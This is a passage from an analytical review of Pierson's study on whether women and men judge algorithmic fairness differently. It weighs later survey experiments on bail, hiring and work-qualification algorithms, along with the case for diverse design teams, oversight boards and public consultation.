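Pierson compares designers with elected politicians. Descriptive representation is the idea that decision-makers should share traits such as gender and race with the people they decide for. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge defended it in 1999 for certain circumstances, such as when a disadvantaged group distrusts its representatives or has not yet worked out its interests on a new issue. Both circumstances could easily arise with algorithms. Pierson suggests that descriptive representation may matter even more among designers than among politicians, because disadvantaged groups can vote against politicians who harm them but often have no such recourse against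 an algorithm.

The lack of a vote is a good reason to want a check on designers, but hiring different designers doesn't provide one. A woman who joins a company's engineering team answers to her employer, and women outside the company can't remove her if she ignores their interests. A right of appeal or a regulator would address the problem more directly.

Pierson also wants representative designers to protect disadvantaged groups, which is a different aim from serving the will of the whole population. Black people make up about 13% of the US population, so a representative team of ten would have about one Black member, who could object but could not win a vote alone. The majority may also want something that harms the minority. In the experiment by Nyarko and colleagues, most people at first preferred a race-blind tool, which can disadvantage Black defendants.

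### Whether men and women differ in later studies

The first follow-up seemed to support Pierson. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and Redmiles (2020) asked 203 online workers how fair it was for a bail algorithm to use each of seven features from the COMPAS data. On a scale from 1 to 7, men rated the features 0.42 points fairer on average than women with similar politics and experience. Men and women also differed significantly on whether using gender was fair.

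The same researchers, joined by Gabriel Lima, replicated neither result in a new version published in 2022, with 329 respondents and eight features. The average difference between men and others shrank to 0.05 points. Men's ratings for using gender were 0.08 points higher, with a standard error of 0.155. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.22 to 0.39, which excludes a half-point gap like the one in Pierson's Google sample.

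The 2022 estimate compares men and women with the same political leaning, so it leaves out any part of the gap that comes from women being more liberal. That part is probably small, because each step toward the conservative end of the five-step political scale was associated with a rise of only 0.10 points in the rating for using gender. Even if men were a full step more conservative than women on average, the gap would grow by about 0.10 points.

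The difference in setting is a better explanation. Pierson told people that using gender would cause fewer women to be recommended science courses, while the bail survey did not mention who would gain or lose. Using gender in bail decisions would, if anything, tend to help women, so anyone who answered Pierson's question with women's loss in mind would not have that reason to object in the bail survey. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues likewise suggest that these gender differences depend on the scenario.

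Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail, with 1,193 Americans in total. Each person read about one algorithm. The "fair" version was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group, the "affirmative" version favoured historically marginalised groups, and the "discriminatory" version favoured historically privileged ones. A fourth set of participants was not told whom the algorithm favoured.

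Lima and colleagues found no significant evidence in either experiment that the choice of algorithm affected men and other participants differently. In the hiring experiment, the more liberal participants were, the more they supported the affirmative algorithm. In the bail experiment, participants who were not white rated the affirmative algorithm 0.79 points fairer than white participants did. The bail result gives some support to Pierson's first premise as it applies to race, which her own samples were too small to examine.

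The null result for gender is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 75 men and 75 others rated each algorithm in each experiment, so the margin of error on a gender difference was about half a point. Men rated the "fair" hiring algorithm 0.65 points fairer than others did and trusted it 0.79 points more. The difference in trust remains significant after correction for the 16 gender comparisons in that experiment, but it could still be due to chance, because the overall test showed no significant pattern.

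Lima and colleagues also never told participants which groups the algorithm favoured. When asked which groups they considered historically marginalised, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities and only 23% mentioned women or, in some answers, men. Most participants were probably not thinking about women when they judged the algorithms, so the experiments are a poor test of how people react to an algorithm that disadvantages women.

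Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, did specify the disadvantage. They told online workers that an algorithm would decide who received a qualification that gives access to better-paid tasks. Some workers saw similar error rates for every group. Others saw an error rate of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, along with differences by race and age.

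The unequal error rates lowered fairness ratings by about 0.4 points, and the drop was not detectably larger among women than men. But when Wang and colleagues told randomly chosen workers that they had failed, ratings fell by one point, and the drop was 0.56 points larger among women. Losing out personally affected people's judgments more than unfairness to their group did.

The table compares the gender differences, all on seven-point scales. The intervals come from the published standard errors or, for Pierson, from the p-value.

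| Study | What people judged | Men minus women or others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson, Google sample | Using gender to recommend courses | 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022 version | Using gender in bail decisions | 0.08 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| Wang and colleagues | An algorithm awarding a work qualification | 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.45 |
| Lima and colleagues | An affirmative hiring algorithm | −0.13 | −0.66 to 0.40 |
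| Lima and colleagues | A "fair" hiring algorithm | 0.65 | 0.14 to 1.17 |
| Lima and colleagues | An affirmative bail algorithm | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.90 |

Other researchers have mostly found that demographics have little effect on views of fairness. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, Albach and Wright (2021) found that only 21 of 4,536 relationships between people's characteristics and their fairness judgments were significant, and none of the 21 involved gender. Araujo and colleagues (2020), who compared human and automated decisions in the media, health and justice, also found little effect of demographics.

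Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and named two, Pierson's and the first version of the bail survey, that had found a significant influence of gender. The bail survey's result disappeared in the larger sample a year later.

Political leaning has predicted views more consistently. In the 2022 bail survey, ratings rose by 0.24 points with each step towards the conservative end, or about one point across the whole scale. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that politics may be among the most important kinds of diversity to consider, at least in the United States. Pierson does not discuss designers' politics, but her reasoning would then apply to them too. Still, liberals and conservatives ranked the eight features in nearly the same order, so a politically mixed team might agree on which features to drop first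 but disagree about how many to drop.

### Whether designers' views affect what they build

Pierson asked people what a program should do, but did not observe anyone designing one. She found no link between academic background and people's answers, so her data give no sign that computer scientists want different things because of their field. If their views as a group are unusual, the difference would have to come from their demographics, such as the share of men among them.

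A designer's opinion may also have little influence on the product. In Pierson's example, using gender makes students more likely to sign up for courses, so the education company has a commercial reason to use it, and an engineer who objects has to persuade a manager. But designers also make many small choices that no manager reviews, such as which errors to check for, and their views could matter more there. Researchers could study this by giving the same data and instructions to teams of different composition and comparing the programs they build.

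Suppose a team builds exactly what its average member wants, an assumption that favors the argument for diversity. If its members answer the course question like the social media sample, a team that is 80% men has a mean answer of 0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 1.7, or 2.66. With equal numbers of men and women, the mean is 2.30, a shift of 0.36 points. With the Google means, the same change moves the team's mean from 2.90 to 2.75, a shift of only 0.15. All four team means are well below the midpoint of 4, so each team would presumably leave gender out.

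Adding women could even move a team further from the public. Before the lecture, the class sample averaged 1.9 on the course question, compared with about 2.75 in the Google sample. If half the students had been women, the class average would have been about 1.75. The comparison is rough because the students had just read an article about a biased algorithm and careless answers probably raised the Google means. But a group can match the population's gender balance and still have unrepresentative views.

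A defender of Pierson could reply that averages are the wrong measure because one person's objection can change a team's mind, but on the course question even a small all-male team would probably include an objector. In the Google sample, 59% of men answered below 4, so a team of five men picked at random would include at least one of them about 99% of the time.

The reply works better for problems that fewer people think of. In the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues, 31% of participants mentioned women or men when asked about marginalised groups. The odds were about three times as high among participants who were not men (mostly women), which implies that roughly 19% of men and 42% of the others thought of gender.

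At those rates, a team of five men has about a 65% chance of including someone who thinks of gender, compared with 87% for a team of two men and three women. The calculation assumes that team members think independently, and it uses answers to a survey question, which may not match what occurs to people at work. Even so, it is a better argument for mixed teams than the gap in average opinions, and it holds even if men and women agree once someone has raised the problem.

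Other reasons for diversity don't depend on what designers believe. Designing algorithms is influential work, and women should have a fair chance to do it even if they would build the same programs as men. Representation may also affect whether people trust decisions. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment on policing by Miller and Keiser (2020), in which Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones only when they felt their group lacked representation among the humans. But Miller and Keiser studied the people who make decisions, and the public rarely knows who designed an algorithm.

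### How other researchers have used the study

Researchers who cite Pierson's paper have mainly used it as evidence about public opinion. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, cite it as earlier work on what influences views of algorithmic fairness and as an example of studying them with surveys. Wang and colleagues cite the finding that students became more favourable to algorithms after the lecture as a reason to expect people with more computer knowledge to see algorithms as fairer. Their own results supported this, as people with low computer literacy gave ratings 0.29 points lower.

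Grgić-Hlača and colleagues came closest to Pierson's purpose. In their 2020 version, they wrote that, to their knowledge, only Pierson had studied whether people's characteristics explain their disagreements about which features are fair. They used their results to discuss who should sit on oversight boards. By 2022, they were citing her gender gap as a result they had not found in their own setting. Lima and colleagues also cite it as a contrast with their own findings.

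Both the 2020 bail survey and the review by Starke and colleagues describe Pierson as finding that women were more opposed than men to using gender as a feature, but they omit that using it would have reduced science recommendations to women. The bail survey was not a direct test of Pierson's result, though this omission makes it look like one. It asked about gender as an input without the loss to women that may have caused the gap between women's and men's views.

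The published version of the review, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022), expanded to 58 studies, almost all with data from Western democracies. The general claim that demographics matter remains common. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) states that age, gender and cultural background significantly influence how people perceive fairness in algorithmic decisions. For gender, the studies above support the narrower claim that men and women sometimes differ, depending on the decision and who stands to lose.

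### Designers, oversight boards and people with experience

Changing who designs algorithms is one way to bring in more views, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues propose another, diverse oversight boards. A company can appoint a board much faster than the computing profession can change its membership, and it can choose members for their politics or experience as well as their gender and race. But a board sees only what the company shows it, often after designers have made the main choices, whereas a designer can object while the program is still easy to change.

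Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also recommend involving people with direct experience of the decision. In their 2022 survey, people who had attended a bail hearing, either their own or that of someone close to them, rated the use of a defendant's juvenile felonies 0.82 points less fair than other respondents did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points less fair. These differences are larger than the gender gap in Pierson's Google sample. The evidence is limited because fewer than 15% of the 329 respondents had attended a hearing, even though the researchers had looked for such people. Those who had attended may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

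Designers can also ask the public, as Saxena and colleagues suggest. In their experiments, people tended to prefer that a loan officer divide $50,000 between two applicants in proportion to their repayment rates. A survey like this can reach far more people than any design team could include. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest asking people before they know how the algorithm has treated them, because an unfavorable decision lowered their fairness ratings more than twice as much as unequal error rates did.

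Designers can learn what they have overlooked from surveys and from people with experience, but they can ignore both, just as they can ignore most oversight boards. A board would give people harmed by an algorithm something closer to a vote only if it could make the company change or withdraw the algorithm, and if someone other than the company chose its members.
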